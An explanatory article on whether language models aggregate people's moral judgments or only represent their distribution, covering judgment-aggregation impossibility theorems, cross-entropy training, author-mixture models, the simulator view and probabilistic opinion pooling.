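# Does a language model aggregate people's moral judgments, or only represent how they are distributed?

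## What is judgment aggregation, and why would it concern a language model?

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can turn its members' yes-or-no answers to several connected questions into one set of answers for the whole group. Courts with several judges, promotion committees and political parties drafting a program all have to do this. The subject is part of social choice theory, the study of collective decisions in economics and philosophy. The best-known results in judgment aggregation prove that no procedure meeting a few modest-looking conditions can always give the group a consistent set of answers, even when every member's answers are consistent.

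Some writers now apply results of this kind to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns from text in which a huge number of people express moral views, and often also from people who rate its answers. It then answers moral questions itself, and Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) note in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that people increasingly rely on such models for moral advice. Writers disagree about whether a model's answer is in some sense the joint answer of the people it learned from. If it is, the theorems ought to apply to it.

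### Three people and a broken promise

Suppose Anna tells a friend that she will help him move house, but stays home that day with a feverish child. Three people discuss whether she is to blame. They agree that she is to blame if and only if she broke a promise (call this p) and her absence was avoidable (call this q).

Person 1 thinks she promised and could have found a babysitter. Person 2 thinks she promised but had no way to get there. Person 3 thinks she could have come, but that "I'll help if I can" wasn't a promise.

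| | p: she broke a promise | q: her absence was avoidable | p and q: she is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's row is a judgment set, meaning their yes-or-no answers to a list of connected propositions. All three sets are consistent, but the majority's row is inconsistent because the group accepts p, accepts q, and rejects "p and q".

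This happens because the majority for p and the majority for q are different pairs of people, who overlap only in person 1. With three conditions, the majorities can have no member in common. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss bearable. Each condition has the support of two employees, but all three reject the sacrifice because each thinks a different condition fails.

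The pattern first drew attention in law. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, illustrates it with *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a confession was coerced and whether it had affected the outcome of the trial. In the three votes Porello sets out, each premise gets a majority, but the conclusion that follows from them, that the trial must be revised, does not. A court in this position can vote directly on the conclusion, or it can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion. In Anna's case, the same three people with the same opinions clear her if they vote on the conclusion and convict her if they vote on the premises.

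### The theorem

An aggregation rule is a function that takes everyone's judgment sets and returns one collective result. Majority voting on each proposition is one such rule, and the table shows it failing. List and Pettit asked whether some other rule would do better. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people and any list of propositions that includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". For all such cases, no aggregation rule satisfies these four conditions together:

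- *Universal domain.* The rule has to work for every possible combination of judgment sets, provided that each person's own set is rational.
- *Anonymity.* If two people swap their judgment sets, the result stays the same. Nobody's opinion has extra weight because of who holds it.
- *Systematicity.* The group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers to that same proposition, and the rule treats all propositions alike. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, separates the two halves of this condition. The half that matters most below is propositionwise independence: what the group concludes about blame may depend only on what its members think about blame, and not on what they think about promises.
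- *A rational output.* The collective judgment set is complete (it takes a side on every proposition on the list), consistent (it never accepts a proposition along with its negation) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the things it accepts).

The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that the group's answer on a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it. In Anna's case, two people accept p, two accept q, and two accept the negation of "p and q", so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", since it has not accepted the negation. But "p and q" entails p, which the group has also not accepted.

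The argument extends to larger groups with an odd number of members by adding people in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who accepts neither. Each pair raises all three counts by one, so the same problem arises. In a group with an even number of members, opinion on "p and q" can split in half, so the rule must accept both that proposition and its negation, or neither. The argument doesn't assume majority voting, so two-thirds rules also fail, as does every other rule that counts heads in the same way for each proposition.

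The result shows that any rule of this kind fails for some combination of opinions, not that groups usually contradict themselves. It also doesn't apply to a vote on one isolated question. List explains that majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments only when the propositions under vote include at least three that are inconsistent together, although any smaller selection from them is consistent. An example is p, q and the negation of "p and q". The theorem also doesn't cover credences, which are degrees of confidence. List and Pettit set these aside and stipulate that a judgment is "always an on or off affair".

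### Ways out

Groups do reach decisions, so they must give up at least one of the conditions or one part of the rational output. List and Pettit go through these six possibilities, and later work adds others.

- The group can narrow the range of opinions it has to deal with: if its members line up from left to right so that supporters and opponents of every proposition stand on opposite sides, majority voting returns the middle person's judgment set, which is consistent.
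- It can give up anonymity and let one person decide.
- It can give some propositions priority, for instance by voting on p and q and deducing the rest, which finds Anna to blame although two people out of three do not blame her.
- It can give up completeness and accept only what a large enough supermajority accepts, which in Anna's case means more than two thirds, so that the group ends up with no opinion on anything.
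- It can live with contradictions.
- It can keep its majority opinions and decline to draw the consequences. List and Pettit consider this and the toleration of contradictions unattractive.

List's review adds distance-based rules, which pick the rational judgment set that differs least, in total, from the members' own sets. For Anna's three judges, this gives a three-way tie among their own sets. Porello prefers to change the logic. He uses non-classical logics that distinguish a single coalition accepting both p and q from one coalition accepting p while another accepts q. With this distinction, majority results can stay consistent.

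According to List, if a group drops anonymity and keeps the other conditions, the only rules left are dictatorships, which return the judgment set of one fixed person whatever the others think. List finds it more promising to give up propositionwise independence, as the priority rules and the distance-based rules do, though members can then sometimes get their way by misreporting their opinions. This option is especially relevant to language models because nothing obvious holds a model to propositionwise independence. The model's output about Anna's blame can depend on what its training text contained about promises and sick children.

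### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary a probability that this token comes next. After a short account of Anna's day and the question "Was she to blame?", it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.35, and spread the remaining 0.20 over "Well", "It" and thousands of other tokens. (These numbers are invented.)

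The model acquires these probabilities in pretraining, when developers train it on an enormous quantity of text by many authors, much of it from the internet. At each point in the text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token the author wrote, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. This adjustment does not depend on which of two disagreeing authors is right. If half the people who write about cases like Anna's blame her and half do not, the model must give both answers a substantial probability to predict them well. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model.

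A pretrained model continues text, and it makes a poor assistant. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into a useful one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that was standard by then, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to score outputs in line with their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. In a related method, constitutional AI, a model does much of the comparing, guided by a written list of principles.

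Decoding, which is separate from both stages, turns the model's probabilities into the text a user sees. It either samples the next token, drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always takes the most probable one. It adds that token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the token after it. With the same model and the invented numbers above, sampling would start the answer sometimes with "Yes" and sometimes with "No", while taking the most probable token would always start it with "Yes".

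### The argument that a model inherits the dilemma

The argument is that training is an aggregation rule, because it takes in the moral judgments of many people, each consistent but disagreeing with one another, and produces a single model that answers moral questions, including connected ones like those about Anna. By the theorem, either the model's answers will sometimes be inconsistent or incomplete, or training violates one of the other conditions, for example by giving some people's opinions more weight than others'. Even if every step holds, the argument doesn't show that the model will contradict itself, since training could violate another condition instead, and a developer might be quite content to give up systematicity.

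Conitzer and colleagues raise the concern that feedback from diverse people will be inconsistent and lead to inconsistent behavior. They cite List and Pettit for the point that naive aggregation of judgments can produce "logically inconsistent conclusions", but add that social choice theory also supplies the tools for preventing this. When developers fit one reward model to comparisons from people with different values, this "implicitly amounts to" a form of preference aggregation, and in their view an opaque or flawed one. They recommend making the aggregation explicit. In one proposal, a jury ranks the candidate answers and an explicit rule merges the rankings before the reward model learns from them.

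Another of their proposals uses a language model that has only been pretrained. Each time a user asks something, the system generates many candidate answers, predicts how a representative set of people would rate them, and returns the winner of the simulated vote. Adding a vote at that point would be odd if pretraining had already aggregated people's judgments. Conitzer and colleagues do not themselves say that a pretrained model has not aggregated anything, but their use of the theory fits that view.

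Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) are blunter in *Mission Impossible*. They treat preference data as votes between candidate actions and infer that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, is "liable to the same pitfalls" as voting. They rely on Arrow's theorem and related results, which concern preference rankings, rather than on List and Pettit. This matters less than it might seem, since List shows how to rewrite a ranking as a set of judgments of the form "x is preferable to y". A greater weakness is that their central proposition needs hardly any aggregation theory. They define universal alignment as never risking an action that some group finds unacceptable, and observe that this is impossible where one group's only acceptable action is unacceptable to another. That is true, but it follows from the disagreement itself and would hold even if nobody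 tried to combine the groups' views.

The argument depends most on the step from one model to one judgment. A newspaper archive is also a single object made from many people's opinions, and nobody thinks the archive blames Anna. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023) makes the comparison tempting because it describes models as retaining the diversity of the social world behind their training data until alignment "chisels away existing moral systems".

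The objection is that a pretrained model outputs a probability distribution over what many different voices (real or implied authors whose style of judgment the model can continue) might write next, and conflicting judgments coexist in that distribution. The theorem does not apply until some later step forms a collective verdict, a yes or no that stands for the whole group rather than for one member.

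Anyone who claims that aggregation happens at some stage of a model's life therefore owes an answer to three questions.

1. What are the inputs? A court has one vote per judge on each issue. Training text has no such structure: one author writes about promises and never about blame, another posts the same opinion a thousand times, and a rater who compares two answers may never state a moral judgment at all.

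2. What is the single output? Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that alignment methods often amount to social choice without the name, and they define an aggregation function in mathematics as one that takes many values and returns a single summary value. For List and Pettit the output must be a set of accepted propositions. A probability of 0.45 for "Yes" is not one, although averaging people's probabilities is a subject with its own theory.

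3. What holds the output, or acts on it? When a court rules, the court is bound by the ruling and the defendant pays. Porello, following List, distinguishes an aggregate attitude, which takes only a group and a voting procedure, from a corporate attitude, which takes a group that is an agent in its own right. If a chatbot's reply is that Anna was to blame, this could be the joint view of everyone who wrote the training text, or the view of one kind of author whom the model happens to be continuing, or a view that belongs to the assistant and to none of them.

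## Why say that a pretrained model only represents a distribution?

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy, which is its average loss over all the tokens in the training text. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the author wrote. It is zero if the model predicted the token with certainty, and large if the model gave the token almost no probability. The case for the objection starts from the effect of this loss when authors disagree.

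### What the loss rewards

Suppose 70% of the authors who write about some act in a given context call it "wrong" and 30% call it "fine". If a model gives "wrong" the probability r and "fine" the rest, its average loss is

L(r) = −0.7 ln r − 0.3 ln(1 − r)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/r + 0.3/(1 − r), is zero only at r = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of about 0.61. Even odds give a loss of 0.69, and complete certainty gives an infinite loss. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is almost zero seven times out of ten and 4.6 the other three times.

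The same holds for any number of possible continuations. Cross-entropy is the entropy of the text, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. The divergence is zero only when the probabilities equal the frequencies. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of pretrained models on this fact.

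Suppose training instead gave a one-point penalty for each mistaken guess and none for a correct one. The best policy would be to guess "wrong" every time and be mistaken about 30% of the authors. This would turn a 70% majority into a unanimous output, much as a majority vote does. Cross-entropy training, by contrast, preserves the minority's 30% share. In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) points out that when the text so far does not settle what comes next, the loss rewards a predictor for spreading its probability, whereas an agent pursuing a goal isn't supposed to act more randomly because it is unsure.

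If equal numbers of authors in the training text agree with each of the three people who disagree about Anna, an ideal predictor gives "yes" a probability of 2/3 on whether she broke a promise, 2/3 on whether her absence was avoidable, and 1/3 on whether she is to blame. Rounding each probability to the nearer answer would reproduce the majority's inconsistent row. But pretraining doesn't round, and the probabilities themselves are consistent because they are the equally weighted average of three consistent sets of answers.

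### A mixture of unseen authors

Getting the frequencies right on each question separately is not enough to predict text well. Someone who writes that Anna had no way to get there is unlikely to blame her two sentences later, so a good predictor has to use what the author has already written. Kang and colleagues express this with a formula:

p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz

Here c is the context, meaning all the text so far, and u is the next utterance. z is the unseen author's state, including beliefs, goals and emotions, which the training text doesn't label. p(z|c) is the probability that the author is in state z given the text so far, and p(u|c,z) is the probability that an author in that state would write u next. The integral multiplies the two for every possible state and adds up the products.

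With only two kinds of author, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the authors in some context are strict and call the act wrong with probability 0.9, while the other half are lenient and do so with probability 0.5. The mixture gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the context mentions that the writer has three small children, and this makes a lenient author four times as likely as a strict one, the sum gives 0.58. The model's own output also shifts the weights. In the original context, once the model has written "wrong", the probability that the author is strict rises from 0.5 to about 0.64, so the next sentence comes from a mixture that gives strict authors more weight.

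The formula is trivially true because any distribution can be written this way, however we sort authors into types, so it doesn't show that a network keeps track of authors. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a toy world to test whether a network does. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without any information about who wrote each one.

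When Andreas sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. These shares are close to the third that each type had contributed. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial internal state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

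The encyclopedia resembles the situation in List and Pettit's theorem because it contains several sets of judgments on the same list of propositions. The network returned one author's set at a time, roughly as often as such authors occurred, rather than a collective set. This is closer to what social choice theorists call random dictatorship than to a vote.

Real authors don't list propositions at random, but product reviews are fairly close to the toy world, since they are short, mostly coherent individually, and contradict one another about whether a product is any good. Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it separated positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy. Forcing the unit to its maximum or minimum made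 the network write praise or complaints. So the network represented the reviewer's attitude, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it had its own opinion of the products.

### Type, attitude and holder

Saying that a pretrained model has reached no verdict can mean that its output is the wrong type of thing to be a verdict, that the output expresses the wrong attitude, or that it has no single holder. These three claims need separate arguments, and they aren't equally strong.

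The claim about type is the easiest to establish, since the theorem doesn't cover a probability such as 0.7 for "wrong", but it gives the least support to the conclusion that the model only represents a distribution. A probability can still be a collective opinion, as when a panel of forecasters agrees on a 70% chance of rain. So whether the model aggregates judgments depends largely on what the 0.7 is a probability of.

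A model's 70% probability for "wrong" is the probability that the next author writes "wrong", which is different from a 70% confidence that the act is wrong. A pollster who expects 70% of a town to condemn Anna may still think she is blameless. *Simulators* makes the same point about truth, arguing that the training objective favors realistic output, whether or not it is correct. A model that produced only true statements would be bad at predicting fiction or celebrities' posts, and predicting people accurately includes predicting their mistakes.

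A prediction of what somebody will say should change with the speaker, while confidence about a fact should not. Andreas describes a test of this difference by Lin and colleagues, who collected questions to which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With a neutral introduction, language models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. The figure rose, but only to 58%, when the introduction attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had deliberated carefully, and it fell below 20% when the introduction contained conspiracy theories. None of the introductions contained facts relevant to the questions. These results fit a model that predicts what a speaker will say much better than one that has a fixed set of beliefs.

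On plain matters of fact the two attitudes tend to coincide. As janus notes, many predictions, such as the year in a timestamp, depend on how the world is and not on any particular agent, and a model improves at these by getting the world right. Someone who thinks there are moral truths that careful writers converge on could hope for the same in ethics. But the loss doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards agreement with the people who wrote the training text, so the model's output on a moral question follows the truth only as far as they do.

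The difference is also hard to see where nearly all authors agree. If asked whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, an ideal predictor would in most contexts answer yes, as would a person with firm convictions. Regenerating the answer many times would not reveal the difference, because nearly all the authors being predicted would say yes. Giving the next line to a fictional torturer would change the output, but a novelist with firm convictions can write that line too. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author who must model the psychology of many characters. However, a novelist also has opinions when not writing.

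janus compares a pretrained model to the laws of physics, which govern the behavior of both a person with goals and a rock with none, without sharing anyone's goals. The model is a rule for continuing text, which janus calls a simulator, and the characters that appear when the rule runs are its simulacra. The simulator is like an agnostic politician who can argue for either party because "there is no psychic unity within him". A role-player with aims of its own could still exist behind the characters, but janus treats this as an extra hypothesis and had seen no evidence for it. Andreas reaches a similar conclusion from the training data. If the people who wrote a corpus hold incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. The beliefs exist only for the individual authors it models in context.

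Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give the best-known illustration in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot playing the first role doesn't pick an object at the start and stick to it, as a person would, but generates each answer to be consistent with the ones before. At any point, a set of objects fits its answers so far, and each new answer removes some of them. If the human gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits. If the human regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start.

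Shanahan and colleagues think that roles work in the same way. The model maintains a distribution over all the characters that the conversation so far allows, without committing to one, and they conclude that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". In Anna's case, a user might learn from the first few replies that the speaker takes promises seriously and has children, then ask whether Anna is to blame, and get "yes" from one run and "no" from the next. Kang and colleagues would not count that as an error, because many different people have those traits and the two runs have sampled different ones.

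The game is a thought experiment, not a measurement. It also uses ChatGPT, a post-trained model, although Shanahan and colleagues say that their account is about base models and that the effect of fine-tuning on it is unclear. They mention in a footnote that the lack of commitment is easy to remove by having the program write down an object in a hidden monologue before the first question. The model would then condition every later prediction on that object.

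### Do pretrained models match what people write?

The argument so far describes an ideal predictor. Kang and colleagues measured how close real models come to one. They tested seven open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 7 and 24 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Both versions of each model wrote a human speaker's next turn eight times for each context, using conversations from five collections. Reddit threads, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat supplied 1,024 contexts each (the last two are collections of people's chats with AI systems). Another 807 came from MultiWOZ, in which people book restaurants and the like, and 306 from DialOp, in which people plan trips.

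One measure is perplexity, which is cross-entropy in another form. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Kang and colleagues reason that if a model has learned how people write, its perplexity on human text should be about the same as on its own samples. The other measure, MAUVE, turns human and model utterances into points in a space of meanings and scores from 0 to 1 how similarly the two sets spread over it, with 1 meaning that they are indistinguishable. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, with the pretrained version first in each cell and the assistant version second:

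| Collection | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on own text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 12.9 / 32.2 | 16.5 / 2.8 | 0.97 / 0.77 |
| WildChat | 3.8 / 5.9 | 7.4 / 2.5 | 0.97 / 0.50 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 3.5 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 2.2 | 0.95 / 0.60 |
| MultiWOZ | 5.1 / 20.1 | 6.3 / 1.7 | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| DialOp | 12.3 / 57.3 | 8.1 / 2.5 | 0.56 / 0.40 |

On Reddit text, the assistant version assigns very high probability to its own sentences but predicts sentences written by people poorly. Its eight continuations are also more alike than the pretrained version's. Their effective number of distinct samples is about 4.1, compared with 6.4 for the pretrained version.

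Kang and colleagues describe the pretrained models' perplexities on human text and on their own text as near parity, but for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, the model's own text has nearly twice the perplexity of the human text. The model seems to spread its probability more widely than the users' actual words justify. Parity is also weak evidence by itself, because a model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have perfect parity and produce gibberish. The better evidence is that the pretrained version has the lower perplexity on human text in every pair Kang and colleagues tabulate, on all five collections.

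The MAUVE scores are less uniform. The larger pretrained models score 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and the two chat collections, but only 0.67 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ and 0.56 to 0.64 on DialOp. On MultiWOZ, the assistant version of Qwen2.5-14B scores slightly higher than the pretrained one. The drop in score after post-training also varies a lot between developers. On Reddit, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model drops only from 0.97 to 0.90. The two kinds of model also differ in their prompts as well as their training, since the pretrained models continued a bare transcript while the assistants were instructed to imitate the user.

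Even so, the results support the view that pretraining yields a fairly good model of how different people write, and that post-training usually makes it a worse one. They are much weaker evidence about moral judgment. None of the five collections is about moral questions, and perplexity averages over every token, most of which would be the same whatever the author thought of Anna. The measurements also use one human reply per context, so they can show that a model's replies resemble people's replies overall, but not that it gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7 where 70% of people would say "wrong".

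Kang and colleagues note that when simulated people fill in personality questionnaires, their results match human norms well, but the correlations between different traits are higher than in real people. They attribute this to the training text, which is a far more reliable guide to how often a word occurs than to how several facts about one person go together. If moral opinions behave similarly, a pretrained model could get the share of people who blame Anna right and still simulate people whose sets of judgments are more consistent than real people's, with fewer of the odd combinations that make aggregation difficult.

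### Where the case is weaker

The calculation with 70% of authors assumes that many authors write in the same context, which almost never happens beyond the first few words. As janus stresses, most prompts that people give to a model appear nowhere in its training data. The data contain no frequency of verdicts on Anna for the model to match, so it extrapolates its 0.7 from other cases, in a way that depends on what the network treats as similar. One can still call the 0.7 right if 70% of people would write "wrong" about Anna, but the training loss didn't measure whether it matched what people would write about her.

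Real models also lose track of who is speaking. Andreas opens his paper with a sample from a 2022 GPT-3 model in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that their mother always made it for them as a child. He grants that real models don't infer an author's state as cleanly as his toy network did. Kang and colleagues report that pretrained models still produce replies that don't belong in the conversation, and may lose some of the speaker's beliefs and intentions over long contexts. They also find it hard to get such models to imitate a speaker who knows little, and the replies tend to show more knowledge than that speaker should have.

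A model that loses track of the voice it is writing in, meaning the kind of author, can give inconsistent answers to connected moral questions. Suppose a model has the right frequencies for the three questions about Anna but forgets after each answer which kind of author gave it. It then draws the three answers independently, and 13 of every 27 sets of answers, or about 48%, are inconsistent. The most common set, at 8 in 27, is the majority's row, a view that none of the three people holds. Anyone who saw this output might conclude that the model had tried to aggregate and failed in the way the theorem describes, when it had only predicted badly. Inconsistent answers from a pretrained model are therefore weak evidence for aggregation, and the objection's claim that conflicting judgments can coexist without trouble holds only for a model that keeps track of the voice.

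Another difficulty is that the model represents, at best, how judgments are distributed in a body of text. Kang and colleagues connect the model's distribution to the human one through two conditions. If training goes well, the model approaches the frequencies in its training text, and if that text is representative, those frequencies match what people write. They concede that the second condition doesn't hold, because pretraining corpora are poorly characterized and reflect the demographics and habits of the web. The loss is computed over tokens rather than people, so prolific authors have more weight than occasional ones, and people who read about Anna but don't care enough to write anything have none. Andreas adds that some text comes from automated processes or from people who don't intend to communicate anything in particular.

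Developers also shape that body of text on purpose. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored about 500 million documents for harmfulness and inserted short first-person moral reflections into roughly 10% of them. Another model had written the reflections to follow a list of principles, and they made up only about half a percent of the training tokens. The researchers then trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on this text with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. After identical post-training, the models trained with the reflections from the start of pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

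A model trained in this way is still a predictor, and the calculation at the start of this section still applies to it. But someone has deliberately changed p(z|c), the weight of each voice in the mixture formula, and added a voice that belonged to no human author. This is similar to deciding who sits on a committee and how many votes each member has.

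## Is a distribution over voices already a kind of collective judgment?

Economists and philosophers call the formula for a mixture of voices linear pooling, and they study it as a way for a group to merge its members' probabilities into one set. Critics of the objection base their main reply on this use of the formula. They argue that if an aggregation rule returns a mixture of voices, then a model that represents such a mixture has already aggregated, and the contrast between representing and aggregating disappears.

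### Averaging instead of voting

Linear pooling gives each member of a group a weight. No weight is negative, and together they sum to 1. The group's probability for a proposition A is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

where P₁(A) is the first member's probability for A and w₁ is that member's weight. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, illustrate the rule with the same pattern of opinions as the three judgments about Anna. They count "yes" as a probability of 1 and "no" as 0, weight everyone equally, and get the ideal predictor's 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for "p and q". One person could hold all three probabilities without contradiction, for instance by thinking that each of the three judges is equally likely to be right.

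Linear pooling has a strong claim to be the natural rule for combining probabilities. Suppose a group wants a rule that handles every combination of coherent probabilities and meets two conditions. One is propositionwise independence, and the other is consensus preservation, which requires the group to be certain of anything that all its members are certain of. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that only linear pooling rules meet both, provided that the list of propositions is closed under "not", "and" and "or" and goes beyond a single proposition and its negation. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) extends this result to many less complete lists. It also compares the result with its counterpart for yes-or-no judgments, where only dictatorships meet the same two conditions.

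The proof for probabilities uses the fact that they have to add up. The two conditions force the group to use the same function for every proposition to turn the members' probabilities into the group's. Consider three possibilities of which exactly one must be true. Each member's probabilities for them sum to 1, so the group's must as well. If the group merges two of the possibilities into one, the total is still 1, so the function has to give the merged possibility the sum of what it gave the two parts. A function that adds in this way and never returns a negative number is a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, and consensus preservation makes the weights sum to 1.

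Now suppose that each person, and the group, can assign a proposition only 0 or 1. If only person 1 accepts some proposition, the weighted average equals person 1's weight, so that weight must be 0 or 1. The same is true of everyone else's weight, and since the weights sum to 1, one person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0.

The dictatorship result needs a richer list of propositions than the three about Anna. With only p, q and "p and q", the group could presume Anna innocent by accepting each proposition only if every judge does and otherwise accepting its negation. The group would then reject all three, which is consistent. This rule violates List and Pettit's systematicity, because it treats a proposition differently from its negation, but it respects propositionwise independence. It becomes inconsistent once "p or q" is added to the list. All three judges accept that Anna either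 broke a promise or could have come, so consensus preservation requires the group to accept it too, even though the group rejects both p and q.

A group can also avoid List and Pettit's impossibility result by dropping their stipulation that judgments are on-or-off, but it is still aggregating its members' judgments. So the fact that a distribution avoids the result doesn't show that it isn't a form of aggregation.

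Averaging is also only one of several pooling rules, and choosing between them is a substantive decision, which supports the reply. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts averaging, or linear pooling, with logarithmic pooling, which raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales. Under the logarithmic rule, any member with some weight can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, which no member can do under the linear rule. Anna's three judges couldn't use the logarithmic rule, because at least one of them rules out each combination of answers. A committee would have to argue about which rule to use, but cross-entropy training selects a weighted average.

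### Drawing one judge by lot

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures* also describes how to sample from a linear pool by picking one agent at random, with chances equal to the weights, and then sampling from that agent's distribution. This suggests that the 1/3 for "p and q" could also be read as the chance of picking the one judge who blames Anna, which doesn't imply that the group is one-third confident of anything.

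Social choice theorists call this procedure random dictatorship. In its usual form, people rank some options, and the favorite of one randomly chosen person wins. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, describes it as perhaps the most studied rule that uses chance, and reports a theorem that Gibbard proved in 1977. With three or more options, random dictatorships are the only rules that are strategyproof and never choose an option when everyone prefers some other one. Strategyproof means that nobody can improve their own prospects by misreporting their ranking. Random dictatorship has this property because your ballot matters only if you are drawn, and then you want it to name your real favorite.

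In a one-paragraph appendix to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) suggest that a pretrained language model implicitly implements a form of random dictatorship. The voters are the people who contributed to the training data, weighted by how much text each wrote. On this view, a model may already reflect "an aggregation of individual preferences" before any fine-tuning, although the makeup of the data biases the result and nobody designed it to be a good voting rule. They offer this as an interpretation, without a proof or an experiment, and their main proposal, a different lottery for use in post-training, doesn't depend on it.

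A drawn judgment set is always consistent, because it is one person's complete row and every individual row is consistent. This requires drawing one person for all the questions, whereas a language model produces text token by token and never explicitly draws a person. An ideal predictor still produces each judgment set with the same probability as such a draw. If the first question is whether Anna broke a promise, it answers "yes" with probability 2/3. After a "yes", only persons 1 and 2 could be speaking, with equal weights, so it answers "yes" to the question about avoidability with probability 1/2, and that answer determines its answer on blame. If its first answer was "no", only person 3 remains. Each of the three rows therefore comes up a third of the time, as it would if someone had drawn a person at the start.

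The lottery is fair only before the draw. With one lot per person, everyone has the same chance of deciding, so the chances satisfy anonymity. After the draw, one person's opinion determines the group's judgment. If person 1 is drawn, the group blames Anna although two of its three members don't, an outcome that Brandt calls "ex post majority dissatisfaction".

By Brandt's measure, the lottery satisfies fewer people than majority rule. When two out of three people prefer one option, majority rule satisfies 2/3 of them, and the lottery satisfies 5/9 on average. All three questions about Anna divide the judges two to one, so the same figures apply to the whole set. The majority's row matches six of the nine individual answers, and a drawn row matches five. But the majority's row is inconsistent, and in this case a drawn row matches as many answers as any consistent row can.

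Andreas's toy network behaved much like this. Its behavior can be read as evidence for the objection or, on the reading in *Jackpot!*, for the reply. It can't decide between them, because random dictatorship and random sampling are the same procedure up to the draw. A pollster who telephones one resident at random also adopts no compromise and gives everyone an equal chance, yet nobody thinks the town has made a decision. The draw becomes a collective choice only if the group treats it as binding. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that a random dictatorship "implements" the chosen person's favorite, but it's hard to find anything that corresponds to implementing in a pretrained model that has merely continued a paragraph about Anna.

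### Beliefs and sentences

Reading the model as averaging opinions leaves a different gap. For the 1/3 to be the group's opinion of Anna, it would have to be a degree of belief that she is to blame. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) point out that people pool opinions for different purposes. For example, three epidemiologists are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030, and the average is 50%. This number might summarize their views for a policymaker. It might also be the credence that the three act on as a group and that others can hold them responsible for. A summary can be accurate even if the people it describes have never formed a group, and it doesn't commit them to anything.

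A pretrained model's probabilities are over sentences, so they don't fit even a summary of people's beliefs very well. Imag
ine two groups of three people. In the first, one person is certain that Anna is to blame and two are certain that she isn't. In the second, all three are one-third sure that she is. Linear pooling of their beliefs with equal weights gives 1/3 for both groups. But the first group would write one flat "yes" and two flat "no"s, and the second would write things like "hard to say, but probably not". A good predictor trained on the first group's text would give flat answers most of the probability, and one trained on the second group's text would favor hedged ones. So the model's distribution keeps a difference that pooling people's beliefs would erase.

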